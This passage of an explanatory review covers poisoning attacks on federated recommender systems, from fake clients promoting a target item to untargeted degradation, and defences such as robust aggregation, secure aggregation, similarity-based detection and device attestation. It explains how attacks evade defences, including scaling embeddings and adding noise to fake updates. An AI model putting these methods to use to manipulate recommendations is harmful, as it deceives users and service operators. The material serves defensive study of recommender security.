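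Later attacks needed no outside information. *Poisoning Deep Learning Based Recommender Model in Federated Learning Scenarios* (Rong, He and Chen, 2022) presents two, A-ra and A-hum, which work only on recommenders that contain a neural network. A-ra draws invented user embeddings at random from a normal distribution, then uploads changes to the item embeddings and the network that raise the target item's score for those users. This works poorly on real users whose devices have treated the target item as disliked, so A-hum first adjusts the invented users until they resemble people who would score it low.

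With 0.5% fake users (about 30 accounts), both attacks reached practically every MovieLens-1M user within a few passes through the data. Their results differed in the smallest attacks. In one comparison, A-ra reached the top fives of 45% of users at its peak and 23% at the end, while A-hum reached 100% at its peak and 57% at the end.

Yin, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Poisoning Federated Recommender Systems with Fake Users*, report the smallest successful attacks. The fake users have no ratings. Their attack, PoisonFRS, estimates which items are popular, averages those items' embeddings, scales up the average and pulls the target item's embedding towards it in each round. If a recommender multiplies embeddings together to get a score, an embedding ten times as long gives a score ten times as high. Without the scaling, the hit ratio was low.

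| Attack | Outside information | Data | Fakes | Users with the target in their top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PipAttack | Item popularity | Films, 6,039 users | 10% (about 600) | 100% |
| PipAttack | Item popularity | Amazon phone products, 13,174 users | 5% (about 660) | 100% |
| FedRecAttack | 1% of interactions | Films, 6,040 users | 3% (about 180) | 97% |
| FedRecAttack | 1% of interactions | Steam, 3,753 users | 3% (about 110) | 98% |
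| A-hum | None | Films, 6,040 users | 0.5% (about 30) | About 100% |
| A-hum | None | Amazon music, 16,566 users | 0.1% (about 17) | About 100% |
| PoisonFRS | None | Yelp, 14,575 users | 0.03% (about 4) | 72% |
| PoisonFRS | None | Films, 138,493 users | 0.03% (about 42) | 99% |

In a test on Steam by its designers, PoisonFRS used a single fake account, about 0.03% of the 3,753 users, to put the least popular game on 98% of users' top-five lists.

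The operator may notice an attack that gains high exposure if it also damages the recommender. *PipAttack* reports that recommendations stayed competitive during its attack, but Rong, Ye and colleagues found that they got worse when they ran it on MovieLens-1M with 10% fake users. Without an attack, the recommender put a film that the user had chosen in the top ten 59% of the time. This fell to 44% under PipAttack and stayed at 59% under FedRecAttack.

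### Attacks on one audience

*Spattack*, published at a 2026 conference, is the federated counterpart of the 2005 segment attack. Both start from a few items that suit the intended audience, such as medicines for older people. In *Spattack*, each fake client invents one group of users who chose those items and another group who chose other items at random, and pushes the two groups' embeddings apart. The client then uploads changes that raise the target item's score for the intended audience and lower it for everyone else.

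The paper reruns seven earlier attacks in the same setting, with 0.1% fake accounts on MovieLens-1M (about six) and 0.2% on Steam (about eight). The table shows the share of each group with the target item in their top five. PSMU is Yuan and colleagues' attack with invented users. One version of PIECK imitates popular items, and the other uses them as substitutes for users.

| Attack | Films: audience | Films: everyone else | Steam: audience | Steam: everyone else |
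|---|---|---|---|---|
| PipAttack | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| FedRecAttack | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| A-hum | 100% | 100% | 100% | 9.6% |
| PSMU | 100% | 32% | 1.6% | 0% |
| PoisonFRS | 10% | 0.02% | 0% | 0% |
| PIECK (imitates popular items) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PIECK (stands in for users) | 100% | 58% | 28% | 0.3% |
| Spattack | 100% | 3.8% | 100% | 6.3% |

Spattack reached its entire target audience on both datasets and only a small percentage of other users. However, the target audiences were small. The percentages reported for Steam are all consistent with an audience of 61 players, so the 6.3% of other players who also saw the game would be about 230 people, well over half of everyone who saw it. Without its refinements, the basic version of the attack reached nobody on either dataset.

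The reruns are hard to reconcile with the original papers. PoisonFRS reached 98% of Steam users in its original test but none in Spattack's, which had about seven times as many fakes. The recommender probably explains most of the difference. Spattack's tests used one in which a neural network combines the embeddings, so enlarging the target's embedding need not raise its score. PipAttack was originally tested with 10% fakes, but in Spattack's tests 0.1% was enough to reach every MovieLens user. Yin and colleagues, however, found that it reached nobody on any of their four datasets with 0.1% fakes. PSMU also failed in their tests, even with 0.5% fakes. They attribute this to the sparse data, in which randomly chosen items rarely resemble a real person's choices.

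Because of these conflicts, an operator can't rely on any one paper for a safe number of fake participants. An attacker has a similar problem, but every client receives the model's structure, so the attacker can choose an attack that suits it.

### Attacks that make everyone's recommendations worse

Some attackers may want to damage a service instead of promoting an item, which researchers call an untargeted attack. *A Survey on Federated Recommendation Systems* (2023) identifies competing companies as the likely attackers. Federated training is vulnerable to these attacks because every user's recommendations depend on the same item embeddings.

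In *FedAttack* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2022), fake clients train on deliberately misleading examples. Each one treats the items that best match its user embedding as dislikes and those that match it worst as favourites. Because the uploads come from ordinary training on bad data, they are hard to tell from those of a genuine user with odd tastes.

*Untargeted Attack against Federated Recommendation Systems via Poisonous Item Embeddings and the Defense* presents ClusterAttack, which pushes the item embeddings into a few tight clusters. A user's scores for items in the same cluster are then nearly equal, so the recommender can't rank them properly. If an attack moved Ana's scores for four films from 4.8, 4.1, 2.0 and 1.2 to about 3 each, small random differences would decide which one the recommender showed her.

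UA-FedRec attacks federated news recommenders, which also learn from the text of articles. Its fake participants push the representations of similar articles apart and those of dissimilar articles together. They also claim to have more data than they do, because many servers give more weight to clients that report more data. A centralized recommender counts each user's clicks itself, so an attacker can't inflate the count just by reporting a higher one.

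### Whether federated training needs fewer fakes

Rong, He and Chen argue that attacks on federated recommenders should in theory be more effective than attacks on centrally trained ones. An attacker in central training can add only a small part of the training data, whereas a fake client changes the model directly through its uploads. A fake client can also do what a fake account does in central training, by inventing ratings and training on them honestly. However, the attacker knows less about real users, and the server can clip uploads.

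The closest to a direct comparison is a test by Rong, Ye and colleagues on the smaller MovieLens dataset. They compared *FedRecAttack* with two attacks designed for central training, one against factorisation models and one against deep-learning recommenders, using hit ratios for the top ten recommendations.

| Fakes | Central attack on factorisation | Central attack on deep learning | FedRecAttack |
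|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.01% | 0.07% | 0% |
| 1% | 0.02% | 0.19% | 0.11% |
| 3% | 0.14% | 1.1% | 74% |
| 5% | 0.33% | 2.1% | 95% |

With 3% fakes or more, the federated attack did far better. With 1% or fewer, the attack on deep learning did slightly better, though all the numbers there are tiny. The federated attack's lead is more impressive because *FedRecAttack* had only 1% of users' interactions, while the central attacks had all of them. But the attacks also targeted different kinds of recommender, and the conflicting PoisonFRS results show that changing the recommender can be enough to reduce an attack's result from 98% to nothing.

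Yin and colleagues took five attacks designed for central training and ran them in a federated system, where the fakes trained honestly on invented interactions. With 0.5% fakes or fewer, no attack reached more than 5% of users. This suggests that federated attacks get their power from choosing uploads freely, but it doesn't show how well the same fakes would have done under central training. Honest training can work when fakes are numerous and data is sparse. In tests by Rong, Ye and colleagues with 5% fakes, choosing the target and the most popular games was enough to reach 72% of Steam users, but the same method reached only 4% of users on MovieLens-1M.

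A fair test would train the same recommender on the same data with both centralised and federated training, add the same number of fakes to each, and give each attacker only what an outsider could realistically learn. None of these studies does that, so although the evidence suggests that attackers need fewer fakes against an unprotected federated recommender, it doesn't show how many fewer.

Whether an attack needs 0.03% or 3% fake participants matters most for large services, where the lower share would cut what an attacker pays for accounts a hundredfold. Yin and colleagues add that one device can simulate many clients, so the attacker may not need to buy more hardware.

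## Detecting fake participants in federated training

Most detectors described so far start from a table of ratings. In federated training the server has no such table, so it can't calculate RDMA, run PCA or look for accounts that rated the same targets.

### What the server can still see

Many designs for federated training also hide the individual updates through secure aggregation. In a common version, each pair of devices agrees on a random number, which one device adds to its upload and the other subtracts. Suppose Ben's and Cy's devices have each calculated a change of −0.4 to the embedding of film T, and they agree on 37. Ben's device sends 36.6 and Cy's sends −37.4. The server can't work out either device's change from its upload alone, but the two uploads add up to the correct total, −0.8. If a fake client joins and contributes 0.8, the total becomes 0, which is also what the server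 would get if every device's change were 0.

| | Central training | Federated | Federated with secure aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each person's ratings | Visible | Hidden | Hidden |
| Each client's update | Not applicable | Visible | Hidden |
| Total of the updates | Not applicable | Visible | Visible |
| Registration and device details | Visible | Visible | Visible |
| When each client took part | Visible | Visible | Visible |

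The operator can still check phone numbers, devices and network addresses, as platforms do now. Participation records might show, for example, that 30 clients always connect together. Counting the items each client changes is less useful. When Yin and colleagues tested the PoisonFRS attack on Yelp data, one fake client changed 83 different items over all of training, while genuine clients changed 76 on average and up to 2,046.

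The server also has the combined model, so it could invent users, as some attackers do, and check whether an obscure item suddenly appears in most of their recommendation lists. This would identify a suspicious item but not the clients promoting it, and it could miss an attack aimed at a small audience.

### Combining updates so that outliers count less

If the server can see individual updates, it can replace the plain average with a rule that limits the effect of extreme values. Researchers call these robust aggregation rules. The standard ones work as follows:

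- Clipping, or norm-bounding, scales down any update larger than a set limit.
- The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value for each number in the model.
- The trimmed mean drops a set number of the highest and lowest values for each number in the model and averages the rest.
- Krum measures how far each client's update is from its nearest neighbours and uses only the update with the closest neighbours. Multi-Krum repeats this several times and averages the updates it picks.

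In the next table, five clients send updates for T. Honest clients send values between −0.1 and −0.3, and each fake client sends 4. The clipping limit is 0.5, the trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values, and Krum is configured for one fake client.

| Rule | One fake (−0.1, −0.2, −0.2, −0.3, 4) | Three fakes (−0.1, −0.3, 4, 4, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.64 | 2.32 |
| Clipping | −0.06 | 0.22 |
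| Median | −0.20 | 4.00 |
| Trimmed mean | −0.17 | 2.63 |
| Krum | −0.20 | 4.00 |

With one fake user, every aggregation rule except the average still moves T's embedding in the honest direction. With three, the median and Krum output exactly the update the fakes submitted. Clipping still limits the size of the change, but the embedding now moves in the wrong direction.

Attackers can also design updates to pass these rules. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) lists several such attacks, including LIE, which starts from the average honest update and shifts each number by a small multiple of the normal variation between clients.

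### Why rarely rated items are exposed

In most federated learning, every client updates every part of the model, so if 1% of clients are fake, they send 1% of the updates for each part. But a recommender's clients update only the embeddings of items they have data on. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking Byzantine Robustness in Federated Recommendation from Sparse Aggregation Perspective* that the server therefore has to apply its aggregation rule to each item separately. If it counted missing updates as zeros, the zeros would outnumber the real updates and the embeddings would barely change.

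Suppose 2,000 honest clients take part in a round on a service with 10,000 items, and four of those clients have interacted with item T. Each client also adds 100 random items to hide its user's choices. About 1% of the other 1,996 clients, or 20, pick T by chance, so T receives about 24 honest updates.

Thirty fake clients join and all send the same update for item T. They are 1.5% of the participants but send 30 of the 54 updates for T, or 56%, so the median equals the fake update. Krum also selects a fake update, because the fake updates are identical. A trimmed mean set to remove 1.5% of the values drops one at each end, which leaves 29 fake updates. For a popular item that 400 of the clients have chosen, 30 fake clients would send only about 7% of the updates.

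The formula that Zhang, Li and colleagues use for the fakes' share of an item's updates gives a general condition. Honest updates are in the majority only if

$$p > \frac{f}{1-f}$$

where $f$ is the share of clients that are fake and $p$ is the share of honest clients that update the item. Here $p$ is 1.2%, so the median fails once fakes pass about 1.2% of participants.

The server could ask each client to add 200 random items instead of 100. T would then receive about 44 honest updates, and the attacker would need 45 fakes instead of 25 for a majority. But uploads would be larger, and Mi and colleagues warn that too many of these invented interactions make recommendations worse.

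Most items in a typical catalogue are rarely rated. On the games platform Steam, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues found that 97% of games had fewer than 200 interactions. If 5% of clients were fake and each one updated every game, each game would receive 197 fake updates. Clients that updated every game would be easy to notice, but an attacker promoting one game needs to update only that game and a few others.

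Secure aggregation makes the problem harder, because the server can't calculate a median of updates it can't see. It could add up clients' updates in groups of ten and take the median of the group totals. But in the example above, about 28 groups would contain a fake and only about 23 would contain an honest update for T. Clipping would have to happen on the devices, where a fake client can skip it unless the server requires a cryptographic proof that each hidden update is within the limit.

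### How the rules did in tests

Zhang, Li and colleagues tested six rules against their own attack, PIECK, on the smaller MovieLens dataset with 5% fake clients, using a factorisation model and a deep-learning model. The last column gives the share of users for whom the factorisation model ranked a held-out film they had chosen in the top ten, which measures how much each rule reduces accuracy.

| Defence | Users shown the target, factorisation | Users shown the target, deep learning | Accuracy, factorisation |
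|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.4% | 100% | 57.7% |
| Clipping | 0.1% | 100% | 55.3% |
| Median | 0% | 100% | 54.9% |
| Trimmed mean | 48.5% | 100% | 55.9% |
| Krum | 0% | 100% | 51.3% |
| Multi-Krum | 59.2% | 100% | 55.7% |
| Bulyan (combines Krum with trimming) | 79.0% | 100% | 55.3% |
| Zhang, Li and colleagues' defence | 0% | 0% | 55.9% |

The median succeeded with the factorisation model because of the dataset, so the result doesn't contradict the majority argument. The dataset's users rate so many films that about 6.7% of honest clients would update an unpopular one by chance. By the formula, the fakes therefore sent about 44% of the target's updates, just short of a majority. On a shop's sparser data, the same 5% of fake clients would have sent well over half.

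None of the six rules weakened the attack on the deep-learning model. Zhang, Li and colleagues suggest that the neural network is easy to poison. They also found that the trimmed mean and Bulyan slightly increased the reach of another attack, A-hum, on the factorisation model, probably because these rules discarded honest updates along with fake ones.

Fakes can also succeed without sending most of an item's updates. Yin and colleagues ran PoisonFRS against a median with a single fake client on the Steam data, and the least popular game still reached 98% of users. By the formula, that client would have sent only about one in 20 of the game's updates. A median ignores how extreme a value is, but each extra value on one side still moves it slightly. PoisonFRS pushes in the same direction for 250 rounds, so these small shifts may have added up. The median did better on a MovieLens table with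 69,878 users, where it cut the attack's reach from 99% to 38% with 0.03% fakes, but not with 0.05%.

*Spattack*, the paper on attacking a chosen audience, tested seven defences. Taking the median of client updates weakened the attack when 0.1% or 0.2% of clients were fake, but stopped working at around 1%. It also made recommendations noticeably worse, because it discards most of what honest clients send. The paper suggests averaging the median with a few of the updates closest to it.

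### Defences built for recommenders

Yuan, Nguyen and colleagues, whose 2023 attack uses fake users, also proposed a defence called HiCS. The server accumulates incoming updates, and in each round it releases only the largest accumulated changes and clips them. *Poisoning Decentralized Collaborative Recommender System and Its Countermeasures* (2024) explains that poisoned updates therefore have no effect until enough have built up. The paper also adapts the idea to systems without a server, where each user's device clips what it receives from its neighbours. HiCS delays attacks more than it prevents them, and Yin and colleagues found that PoisonFRS worked nearly as well against HiCS as against no defence.

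UNION, the defence that accompanies ClusterAttack in *Untargeted Attack against Federated Recommendation Systems via Poisonous Item Embeddings and the Defense*, targets attacks that make everyone's recommendations worse. ClusterAttack squeezes item embeddings into a few tight clusters, so UNION asks honest devices to do the opposite:

1. Each device trains on an extra task that spreads the item embeddings out evenly.
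2. The server applies each client's update separately and measures the average distance between items.
3. If the clients fall into two groups by this measure, the server discards the smaller group.

On MovieLens-1M without an attack, the recommender put the next film a user chose in its top five 3.55% of the time. ClusterAttack with 5% fake users cut this to 1.95%, and UNION raised it to 3.29% when combined with Multi-Krum and 3.35% with clipping. In a further test, an attacker who knew about UNION and also trained on its extra task did less damage, because the two goals conflict. UNION requires access to every client's update, so it can't run under ordinary secure aggregation. It was tested only against attacks on overall quality, and it may miss an attack on one film, because moving one film's embedding hardly changes the average distance between all films.

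The defence in the last row of the table above runs only on users' devices, so it is compatible with secure aggregation. Each honest device identifies popular items from how fast their embeddings change, as PIECK does, and trains with two extra terms. One makes popular and unpopular items harder to tell apart, so that an attacker can't easily copy what makes an item popular. The other pushes the user's embedding away from those of popular items, so that an attacker can no longer use them to approximate users' embeddings. With both terms, accuracy fell from 57.7% to 55.9% on the factorisation model and from 45.4% to 43.7% on the deep-learning one. With either term alone, at least one version of PIECK still reached a quarter of users or more.

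Some general federated systems score each client by how much its updates help. *Secure-CHG* (2026) first filters out suspicious clients, then weights the others' updates by a reputation based on their past contributions. This resembles the Influence Limiter, where an account has to earn its influence. *Towards Fair, Robust and Efficient Client Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (2024) estimates the true update from all the clients' updates and scores each client against that estimate, so it needs no test data, which a federated server may not have.

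Neither is designed for recommenders, where two problems are likely. If fake users send most of the updates for T, an estimate based on all the updates may follow the fake ones. A score based on overall accuracy would miss a promotion attack, which barely affects accuracy. In the *Spattack* tests on MovieLens-1M, the held-out film appeared in the top ten for 7.83% of users without the attack and 7.85% with it.

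### Looking for clients that resemble one another

FoolsGold, a 2018 defence against Sybil attacks on federated training, uses the idea behind group detectors. Fake clients share a goal, so their updates should point in nearly the same direction round after round, while honest clients' updates should vary more because their data differ. The server measures the similarity between clients' updates and gives less weight to clients that are too alike. Unlike taking the median of the updates, this doesn't require most clients to be honest.

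PoisonFRS would be easy to detect in its basic form, because all its fake users send the same update for T in a given round. Yin and colleagues therefore added random noise to each fake user's updates. With the noise, the attack reached 72% to 79% of users on the Yelp data with no defence, almost the same as without noise.

Fake participants can add random noise to their updates to look less alike. This weakens the attack little because the noise mostly cancels out when the server adds up the updates. Suppose an embedding has 32 numbers and each fake's push on the target item T has length 4. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every number cuts the expected similarity between two fakes from 1 to about 0.33. The pushes of 30 fakes still add up to a length of 120, while the noise adds up to only about 31. Noise weakens the attack more if the server clips updates. It increases the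 length of each update to about 6.9, so clipping to 4 leaves only about 2.3 of each fake's push.

Genuine clients' updates are also hard to use as a standard of comparison because they vary widely with people's tastes. In a plot of updates from the ClusterAttack paper's tests, the fakes sat among the genuine ones, and some genuine ones looked like outliers.

### How many fake clients are plausible

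*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) argues that research on federated attacks greatly overstates the danger. Many papers let the attacker control 20% or more of the clients. For Google's keyboard app, with about a billion installations, 25% would be 250 million phones. The paper considers at most 0.01% of clients plausible for an attacker who sends arbitrary updates, which requires breaking into the device, and up to 0.1% for one who only feeds bad data to an unmodified app.

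One argument that fake participants are unlikely in federated training is that they would be expensive and difficult to create. An attacker would have to buy phones at about $25 each and remove their protections, rent a network of hijacked phones, or take over a popular app. The attacker would then have to avoid security software and keep up with changes to the app. Someone with that much control could make money more directly by stealing passwords or committing bank fraud.

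They then tested attacks on image and purchase-record classifiers, using between 1,000 and 34,000 simulated clients. With robust rules and 1% fakes, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point in most settings. Clipping did about as well as the more complicated rules and is much faster when thousands of clients take part in each round. Even the plain average held up fairly well, because the server picks so few clients per round. If 0.01% of clients are fake and the server picks 50, only one round in 200 includes a fake. The size of the accuracy loss is unclear, though, because the paper reports a fall of ten points in one place and about two in another for the same attack on handwriting data.

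The argument has gaps when applied to recommenders. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that the service has already dealt with Sybil attacks, and say that a provider facing millions of fake accounts should improve its device checks before deploying federated learning. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues start from the opposite assumption, that an attacker can add clients on a shopping site by registering accounts. Yin and colleagues agree that taking over real people's devices is expensive, but an attacker who can run many fake clients on one device doesn't need to take them over.

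Second, Shejwalkar and colleagues tested only attacks on overall accuracy, in models where every client updates everything. In a federated shop with ten million products, where each device adds 30 random products to its upload, about 0.0003% of honest clients would send an update for a product that almost nobody has bought. If 0.01% of clients were fake, the share they accept as plausible, and all of them sent updates for that product, 97% of its updates would be fake.

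Picking few clients per round doesn't help much in this case. If the server picks 2,000, a fake takes part in roughly one round in five, while an honest update for the product arrives about once in 170 rounds, so honest clients have little chance to undo the damage. The server could wait until 20 different clients had sent updates for a product, but this would delay every new product by thousands of rounds, and 20 fakes would reach that threshold first.

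### What device checks change

Device attestation lets a phone prove to a server that it is a real device running an unmodified app. Shejwalkar and colleagues mention SafetyNet, Google's attestation service for Android at the time. If the server accepts only one client per attested phone, an attacker needs a phone as well as an account for each fake client. The table uses $25 per phone and $0.10 per account. The account figure is roughly the price of a verification code on several large platforms.

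| Users of the service | Fakes at 0.01% | Cost of accounts only | Cost of phones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 100 | $10 | $2,500 |
| 10 million | 1,000 | $100 | $25,000 |
| 1 billion | 100,000 | $10,000 | $2.5 million |

Attestation makes the attack 250 times as expensive, but a seller could still afford it on a small service. The seller can also resell the phones or use them to promote other products.

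A greater benefit may be that an unmodified app trains honestly on whatever its user does. An attacker can still tap on products to invent a history, but can't upload arbitrary numbers. In tests by Yin and colleagues, small numbers of fake participants that trained honestly achieved little. But an attacker who bypasses attestation on a modified phone can upload anything, which is why Shejwalkar and colleagues allow for a few such devices.

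Attestation excludes some genuine users, such as those who have modified phones or use the service through a web browser. Their ratings would no longer contribute to the model, although the service could still send them recommendations.

Sometimes the participants are companies, such as shops that train a shared recommender without exchanging customer records. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider arbitrary updates from such companies unlikely, because contracts bind them and professionals maintain their software. Attackers can still create fake customers on a shop's website, but each shop holds its customers' ratings and can run the ordinary detectors on them before training.
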